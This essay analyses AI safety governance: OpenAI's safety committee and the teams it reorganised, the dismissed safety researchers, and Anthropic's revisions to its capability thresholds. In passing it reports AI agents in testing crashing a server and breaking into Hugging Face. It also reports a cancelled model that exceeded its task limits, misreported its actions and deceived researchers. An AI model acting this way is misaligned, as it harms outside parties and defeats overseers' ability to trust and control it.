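A veto is useful only if the people who hold it find out about problems in time. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests, and that the committee would also have regular contact with the safety and security teams. According to Caputo, the formal route for a warning at the time ran from the team that tested models to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass the case to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal. If the group concluded that a finding was harmless, the board might never learn of it.

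Caputo proposes that the board confirm the group's members, protect them from dismissal and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and take money from other work. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources for free. But the committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full time on overseeing the company for them. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they are employed by the business that the committee oversees.

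This weakness mattered in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to a test of its AI agents on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

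All of this happened before release, so the power to halt a launch would not have helped. The committee's remit does cover how OpenAI develops models, but the uses of its powers that Kolter described all concern releases. If more of the danger comes from models still in testing, the committee could lose much of its value through drift, even if its formal powers stay the same.

Staff who speak up give directors another source of information. In autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press or knowingly overstepping their roles in dealing with outsiders, and they warn that the firings have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side of the dispute, but if they are right about the fear, the committee will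 hear less from the people best placed to contradict management.

Its newest member, Christiano, led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and joined in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wants only compliant overseers. However, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Before he arrived, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

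### Quiet influence and loud exits

Defenders of advisory boards argue that most of the boards' work is invisible. A good adviser talks a company out of a bad product before the public hears of it, so a list of public defeats makes boards look weaker than they are. The example of Axon's board supports this argument. Its former members credit it with keeping facial recognition off the company's products and with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The second example is especially persuasive because Axon had already developed the tool.

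The board had the same advisory role in those successes as it did when it failed over the drones. One difference may be that the chief executive cared more about the drones. Fortune (2022) reports that Smith had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019, when he described the idea in a book. Advice probably works best when management has not made up its mind. A company that wants a check on its management's strongest convictions needs to give somebody the power to veto decisions.

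Members of an ethics board with no formal power to penalize a company can still do so by resigning. Futurism reports that Danielle Citron, a law professor on Axon's board, warned that resignations were likely. Axon backed down from its Taser-drone plans on Sunday, June 5, according to *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, and nine board members announced their resignations the next day. The threat may have had more effect than the resignations, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the wider outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked members of the public as well as the board. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Axon described its decision as a pause.

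Board members lose influence when they resign. The nine who resigned gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of products that police suppliers were still only considering, and they could not resign again if Axon revived the drone. Resignations also do little harm to a company that doesn't want to keep its board. When Google's council started to fall apart, Google closed it and continued its AI work.

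## Safety teams: budgets, reporting lines and reorganisation

An oversight committee can act only on dangers that somebody has found, and finding them is the job of a company's safety teams. A company can weaken such a team without repealing any rule, usually through some combination of five steps:

1. Promised resources do not arrive. Safety researchers experiment on large models, and without computing power they can do little more than write memos.
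2. The head leaves, and the team loses the person executives listened to.
3. The reporting line moves, so that the team answers to the people whose work it checks.
4. Management spreads the tasks among other teams, and nobody is left to compare the results.
5. The separate voice goes. People still work on safety, but objecting is no longer anyone's main job.

A company can weaken a safety rule without changing its text, and it may have a good reason for each step. For example, if a framework requires tests before every release, and a company has 20 testers and four releases a year, each release gets five person-years of testing. If the company then cuts the testers to ten and raises the releases to 20, each release gets half a person-year, and the company still complies. Better tools might make up the difference, but if they don't, the rule has drifted, meaning that its wording is the same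 but releases are tested less thoroughly.

### Superalignment and its fifth of the computing power

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July, which Lawfare calls "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense is computing power.

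The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and none that it acquired later. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 four years later, the promised 20 units would fall from 20% of the total to 2%. OpenAI also said afterwards that it had promised the computing power to research on aligning superintelligence in general, not to this particular team. Critics replied that OpenAI had still broken the spirit of the promise, because it had refused the team computing power and given it no plan for when it would get any.

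Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. His departure therefore looks like a result of the team's weakness as much as a cause of its end.

OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months into its four-year plan and said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do". In a joint reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). They promised to continue safety research on different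 timescales and said they would accept delays to a model's release if it had not yet met their safety bar.

The amount of computing power the team received is not public, so outsiders cannot measure the shortfall. Lawfare's explanation is that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because OpenAI kept another team that tested models for catastrophic risks.

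OpenAI also set up its Safety and Security Committee within weeks. Superalignment did research, while the committee reviewed other people's findings. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) nonetheless describes the committee as a new team with the same charge. A company that makes this kind of replacement may produce less safety research for the committee to assess.

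The losses continued that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of future AGI systems, about 16 remained. The article names eight of those who left after Sutskever and Leike, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo's estimate depends on whom he counted. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff in 2026 almost certainly covers a broader group, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the work Kokotajlo had in mind recovered.

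### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. In October 2024 its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready. He said one reason he left was that OpenAI limited what he could publish.

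The closure led to at least one more resignation, that of Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who had worked closely with Brundage. She told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended when their leaders left. A company that valued a team's function would normally look for a new head, as it would if its finance director resigned. OpenAI may have thought other teams could do the work equally well, but the two closures suggest that the teams' standing depended on particular people, which is the kind of stability that Rixen and Viola distinguish from path dependence. Neither team had lasted long enough, or become necessary enough to other departments, to be hard to close.

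Brundage said he was helping to move some of his team's projects to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI had set up in September 2024 to keep its work and culture in line with its stated mission. OpenAI dissolved that team too, in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026). Some of the same work may therefore have changed hands twice in about 16 months. Each move can preserve the tasks but lose the contacts and half-finished ideas of the people who did them.

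Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his letter of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. Their reasons differ too much to count as a single trend, but Sharma's letter suggests that a safety team can remain in place while its members feel they are losing influence.

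### Safety moves under research

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

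The merger made one executive responsible both for making progress on models and for finding reasons to slow down. Glaese may care a great deal about safety, but disagreements between the two sides now reach her first, and she can settle them before anyone more senior hears of them. The change also came at a commercially sensitive time: OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several former staff had already moved to Anthropic, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*.

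A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team followed weeks later. The company had created it in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design ways of containing them. The team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

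In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin's summary of that report, *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, apparently without cutting any jobs. The company described this as streamlining.

OpenAI then denied the Financial Times report's main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

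Both sides describe the same arrangement, with separate owners for separate dangers, but disagree over whether to call it a team. It matters more whether anyone still combines the test results, because a model with moderate skill in biology and a strong ability to work unsupervised could be more dangerous than either test alone suggests. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain could still put it together if she has the time, the staff and the authority to demand more tests from each group.

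| OpenAI team | Founded | Ended | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | OpenAI redistributed it across the company |
| AGI Readiness | No clear public date | October 2024 | Other teams took it over, including Mission Alignment |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Reported for July 2026, but OpenAI denies it | Separate leaders handle separate dangers and report to Jain |

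### Two accounts of three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the start of October 2026. According to Korbak and colleagues, Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and Balesni had tested whether models behaved as intended. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

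OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three people it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not publicly identify the information or the policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also sent staff a memo.

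The researchers' account is more specific about what they were doing. Korbak's job included serving as the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

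Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work, and a rule that seems clear to lawyers may be unclear to a researcher whose manager encourages outside contact. The researchers say that people at OpenAI had considered such conduct normal a month earlier. The best evidence would be the policy, a description of what the three shared, and how the company treated other employees who had shared similar material, but none of this is public.

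An older dispute raises a similar problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment until OpenAI fired him in 2024, said he had received an official warning for giving the board a memo about the theft of AI secrets. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises an interview in which he also said the company questioned him about the team's loyalty before firing him. This is again one side's account. But a safety team is useful partly because it can report bad news to people above its managers, and a warning for doing so would discourage others even if the company had other reasons to fire him.

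### The author of the launch reports resigns

David Robinson complained about the pace of work at OpenAI in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, led transparency work on its safety team, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the company's problem was its culture and that another rule would not fix it.

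OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing models in stages, watching for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Robinson called this trial and error and argued that it guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow as the models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his colleagues but writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

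OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures answer part of Robinson's criticism, but most would also fit the pattern he objected to, in which the company strengthens a safeguard after it fails.

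Robinson's resignation seems to have been separate from the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the essay, reported no connection. Robinson's account is useful because he worked inside the launch process for years. It suggests that being close to a launch does not give safety staff enough time to examine it.

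### Google and Meta

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru left after Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. In February 2021 Google put the team under a new executive, Marian Croak, and dismissed the other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company.

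As at OpenAI five years later, the company said it dismissed the researcher over the handling of sensitive information, while the researcher's supporters saw retaliation. Companies need to protect secrets, but vague information rules put safety staff at greater risk than most employees, because safety staff more often have reason to copy evidence, write critical papers or talk to outsiders.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that built generative AI products. Others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI.

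The Google team kept its name but lost its leaders and some of its freedom to publish, so a count of teams would miss the damage. Most of the people on Meta's team stayed at the company but no longer formed a team, a change that would not show up in a count of employees.

### Does embedding strengthen oversight or dissolve it?

OpenAI has explained its reorganisations only briefly, but there is a serious case for putting safety staff inside model development. People who work with a model during training can find problems while they are still easy to fix. A separate team often sees the model near the end of development, when any serious finding means a delay. Some safety methods are also part of training itself. Heidecke's work at OpenAI, for example, included rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules as it learns. A separate team could invent such a method but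 would need the training staff to apply it.

A separate safety team can easily become isolated, as NASA's safety staff were before the Challenger launch. Although Superalignment had two prominent leaders and a public promise of resources, Leike still struggled to get computing power. A research executive who is also responsible for safety can allocate computing power directly.

Critics worry about what that executive will do when the two goals conflict. An embedded tester may depend on the project's manager for promotion and may be asked to help with the product near a deadline. Working with the same people every day also makes it easier to accept their assumptions. If safety staff become part of the project, their reviews may merely confirm what the engineers already concluded, as NASA's upper review tiers did before Challenger.

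Much of this argument rests on a confusion between where people work and whom they report to. A tester can sit with the engineers, join their meetings and use their tools while reporting to a manager elsewhere, who sets her pay and can take her objections to the board. Closer collaboration is a good reason to move her desk, but it doesn't justify changing her reporting line, a change OpenAI made in its July merger.

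A single leader can act faster and can order researchers to fix what the testers find, which helps as long as the leader wants the problem fixed. When the leader doesn't, the testers need someone else to report to. At OpenAI, that would have to be the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, so the merger makes both more important. If either body hears only from the merged leadership, the merger will probably weaken oversight even if it improves everyday safety work.

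### What headcount, computing power and blocked launches can show

Three kinds of evidence would help to tell whether embedded staff have gained influence or lost it.

| Evidence | If embedding strengthens oversight | If it dissolves oversight | What is public about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | The time people spend on safety holds steady or grows | People keep their safety titles but do more product work | Kolter's figure of about 200 people in 2026, and Kokotajlo's count of a narrower group in 2024 |
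| Computing power | Safety keeps its share when a launch is near | Product work takes that share when a launch is near | The promise of 2023, with no figure for what the team received |
| Blocked launches | Objections delay or stop launches that management wanted | Objections become rare, or executives overrule them | Two delays that Kolter described, and the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Headcount is the easiest measure of safety work to publish, but also the easiest to misread. If 30 people with safety in their job titles spend 40% of their time on it, they do the work of 12 full-time staff. Computing power is harder to disguise, but the figure depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product, so a company could raise its safety share by counting more of its ordinary training. The figures would be more useful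 if the company used the same definition every year and reported research on future dangers separately.

Blocked launches are the best evidence because they show what happens when safety costs money. In late September 2026, about eleven weeks after news of the merger, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to use in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the next month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of a task and at reporting what it had done. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests.

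The cancellation is good evidence against the claim that the merger had left safety staff powerless, because OpenAI gave up a major launch after their tests produced a clear result. It is weaker evidence that safety staff were independent. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, so a purely commercial manager might have cancelled the launch too. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. Nobody has disclosed whether Jain could have stopped the launch if Glaese or Altman had disagreed.

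A harder case would be a model that customers would love and that only the safety staff wanted to hold back. To judge how OpenAI handles such cases, outsiders would need to know how many launches the safety staff opposed, what they asked for, and how often executives went ahead anyway. Staff who opposed ten launches and stopped one would have much less influence than staff who opposed two and stopped one, but the public would see a single cancelled model in both cases.

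## How capability thresholds are rewritten

Safety staff have a better case for holding back a model if the company has already promised in writing to stop when a test gives a certain result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained several such promises. In 2025, for example, if tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make and use a biological weapon, the company had to stop training or releasing the model unless certain safeguards were ready.

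People in the field call this an if-then commitment. A company can loosen it at any of four steps, and Anthropic has loosened all four at some point.

| Step | How to loosen it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Require a higher level of ability, or drop a danger | Removed its lower threshold for AI research ability (February 2026) |
| Test | Test less often, or rely more on judgment | Extended the interval between full tests from three months to six (October 2024) |
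| Safeguard | Protect against fewer attackers | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders (May 2025) |
| Halt | Replace a duty to stop with a goal or a report | Dropped its general promise to pause (February 2026) |

Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold and its safeguards need another four months. Managers who don't want to wait can redefine the threshold, call the test inconclusive, accept a weaker safeguard or waive the required halt. Any one of these is enough to let them release the model. Outsiders will probably notice a waived halt, but they are much less likely to notice that a test got easier.

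Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also interprets the policy and approves decisions to develop or release models under it. Nobody outside the company has a vote. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log what changed, so the policy's history is easier to follow than most.

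### The policy before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but included an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened the clause. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it no longer required an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also have to press the US government to regulate.

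The October 2024 rewrite also changed the testing rules. Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of its own rules in four small ways during the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version doubled the interval between rounds. In one subject, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required, and the new version dropped that number. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had taken time from better testing, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shortfall would have been a breach under the new rules.

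Another threshold covered models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint". A model reaching it would trigger more testing and faster preparation, but stronger safeguards would not automatically be required. The same rewrite added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer more duties. By the earlier tests for telling erosion from revision, the 2024 version contained both gains and losses.

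Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but gave up its promise to define the tests for each level of danger before it reached the level below. In May, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its strongest models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to protect against, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting access to a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past those safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

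That may well be right about weapons. But the company relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to start meeting it, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether this argument or the need to comply came first.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that description.

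| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if adequate safeguards aren't ready, unless it uses the escape clause | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one set at the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, set at doubling the pace of AI progress |
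| Security against state-backed theft | A requirement for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

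Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It wrote that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

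Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the safeguards now stay weak, whereas the old policy would have kept them strong.

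Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay also don't cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which one rival is careless. The first applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have a comparably powerful model. The second applies only if it has "strong evidence" that all such rivals can show they have contained catastrophic risk.

The additions are substantial, though. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and openly state when a model poses a significant danger. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer. Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. The goals are not binding, but the company said it would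 publicly grade itself on them.

One early goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap was for the company to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system that did this by October 6, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap's October edition also added a plan for a policy on how fast AI development should go. Meeting a goal early is a good sign, but a company that chooses its own goals, partly for being achievable, should be expected to meet many of them.

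In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the broader escape clause was layering (adding new rules to existing ones) and version 3.0 was displacement (replacing existing rules). Anthropic spent more than two years adding exceptions to the promise before removing it, which fits the idea that staff held an informal veto that weakened over time.

### The moving threshold for AI research

The threshold for AI research has changed more often than any other part of the policy, and it has come closest to binding. Anthropic worries that AI capable of speeding up AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner than expected.

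On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, the lower of the two then in force. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Although Anthropic did not concede that Opus 4.6 had reached it, the company had published a report on the model's sabotage risks that covered much of what the full case would have required.

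The new threshold was a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. The difference is large because doubling research effort does not usually double progress.

In July, Anthropic rewrote the definition again. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and a further speed-up likely to follow. To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit,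 for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic also described a case that would not meet the threshold. If other sources of progress slow to half their old pace and AI tools double what is left, the total pace stays the same. The threshold is not met, even though half of all progress now depends on AI. Anthropic reasoned that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not evidence of that. This exclusion narrowed the definition, but the words "or expect" widened it, because Anthropic no longer had to wait for a model that had already sped up progress.

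Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 rated the danger from automated research as low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside nonprofit, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A companion study by METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

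Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In a November 2 filing, it wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. It also disclosed that it had once failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On November 9, it wrote in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the second statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

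Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity, systematic checks on how its models behave, and Risk Reports with outside review. Some of this work was already under way. Anthropic does not have to stop unless one of the two promises about rivals applies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says people at the company had understood the old policy to require a pause or slowdown at about this point.

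Smaller changes since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer, and Anthropic has to disclose that it has made a redaction. But fully unredacted Risk Reports, which used to go to all staff with regular clearance, now have to reach only 200 employees. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised that "separate internal reviewers" would criticise each report, but in version 3.4 it promises only to ask for internal feedback. The April changelog mentions a revision to how the company uses such feedback, but Anthropic left it out of its website summary of that month's changes, which suggests that even an attentive reader can easily miss a change.

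### Karnofsky's case against the old promises

Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He thinks the old rules were making safety work worse, and he doesn't present the change as a sad necessity.

Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that a Risk Report should be easier to write truthfully if it carries no automatic penalty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, at enormous cost. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He doesn't think the company ever made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

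Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic had no way to put the safeguards for the higher levels in place in time without stopping development, possibly for years. The company's leaders thought models were fairly likely to reach those levels within two years, and the safeguards would have had to keep out hackers backed by governments. Staff had worked hard on earlier requirements that were difficult but achievable, and he credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak. The next requirements seemed so far out of reach that staff felt little urgency about them.

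Karnofsky also doesn't expect a pause by one company to alarm the world into action. There may be a long period in which a developer can't show that its model is safe and nobody else can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on stronger protections against weapons misuse in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a costly controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if it had paused on those grounds, many people would have dismissed the pause as a false alarm.

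### What critics reply

Many critics accept much of this but still object because they understood the promise differently. One says in online discussions of the rewrite that Anthropic employees insisted on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The critic sees expecting to revise a commitment's details as quite different from keeping the commitment only if everyone else does. Others say that people chose jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky answers that his own writing on the subject always discussed escape clauses, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

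The old policy was easy to misunderstand because the public commitment was on the first page and the exception was in a footnote.

The events of November expose a weakness in the argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met nine months after it removed the pause, as Karnofsky would predict. But it was writing to investors, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can end up in court. METR also thought the line might have been crossed by July, when admitting it would have had fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. Removing the penalty may have helped, but it evidently wasn't enough on its own. Another remedy is to have METR or a regulator decide when a model has crossed a threshold. The company's fear of the consequences would then matter much less, and the consequences could stay in place.

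Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They reason that if Anthropic couldn't get its safeguards ready, it had three choices: pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and be tempted to play down the added risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused anyway. They also value the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

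They still object that a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts more scrutiny than one that publishes a worrying report, so dropping the promise makes a dangerous release more likely. They also worry that rivals may copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reporting. Finally, they argue that Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. This last complaint is hard to answer because neither measure would require a company to fall far behind its competitors.

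### Why one company's promise is unstable

A simple game shows what Anthropic means by a collective action problem. Companies A and B each have a model whose safeguards aren't ready, and each must choose whether to pause or proceed. In each pair of invented numbers, the first is how much A likes the result and the second is how much B likes it.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
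| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause, which gives each of them 3, to a race, which gives each of them 1. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by proceeding and only 3 by pausing. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 1.

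Suppose that A publicly promises to pause whatever happens. B has no reason to pause too, because it gets 4 by proceeding and only 3 by pausing. A then gets 0 and could get 1 by breaking its word. The promise will hold only if A would lose more than 1 by breaking it, through a damaged reputation, departing staff or fines. A company that can amend its own policy can reduce that loss by changing the promise before it has to keep it. This is one way to read version 3.0. Karnofsky answers that a change at the last minute would have set a worse example.

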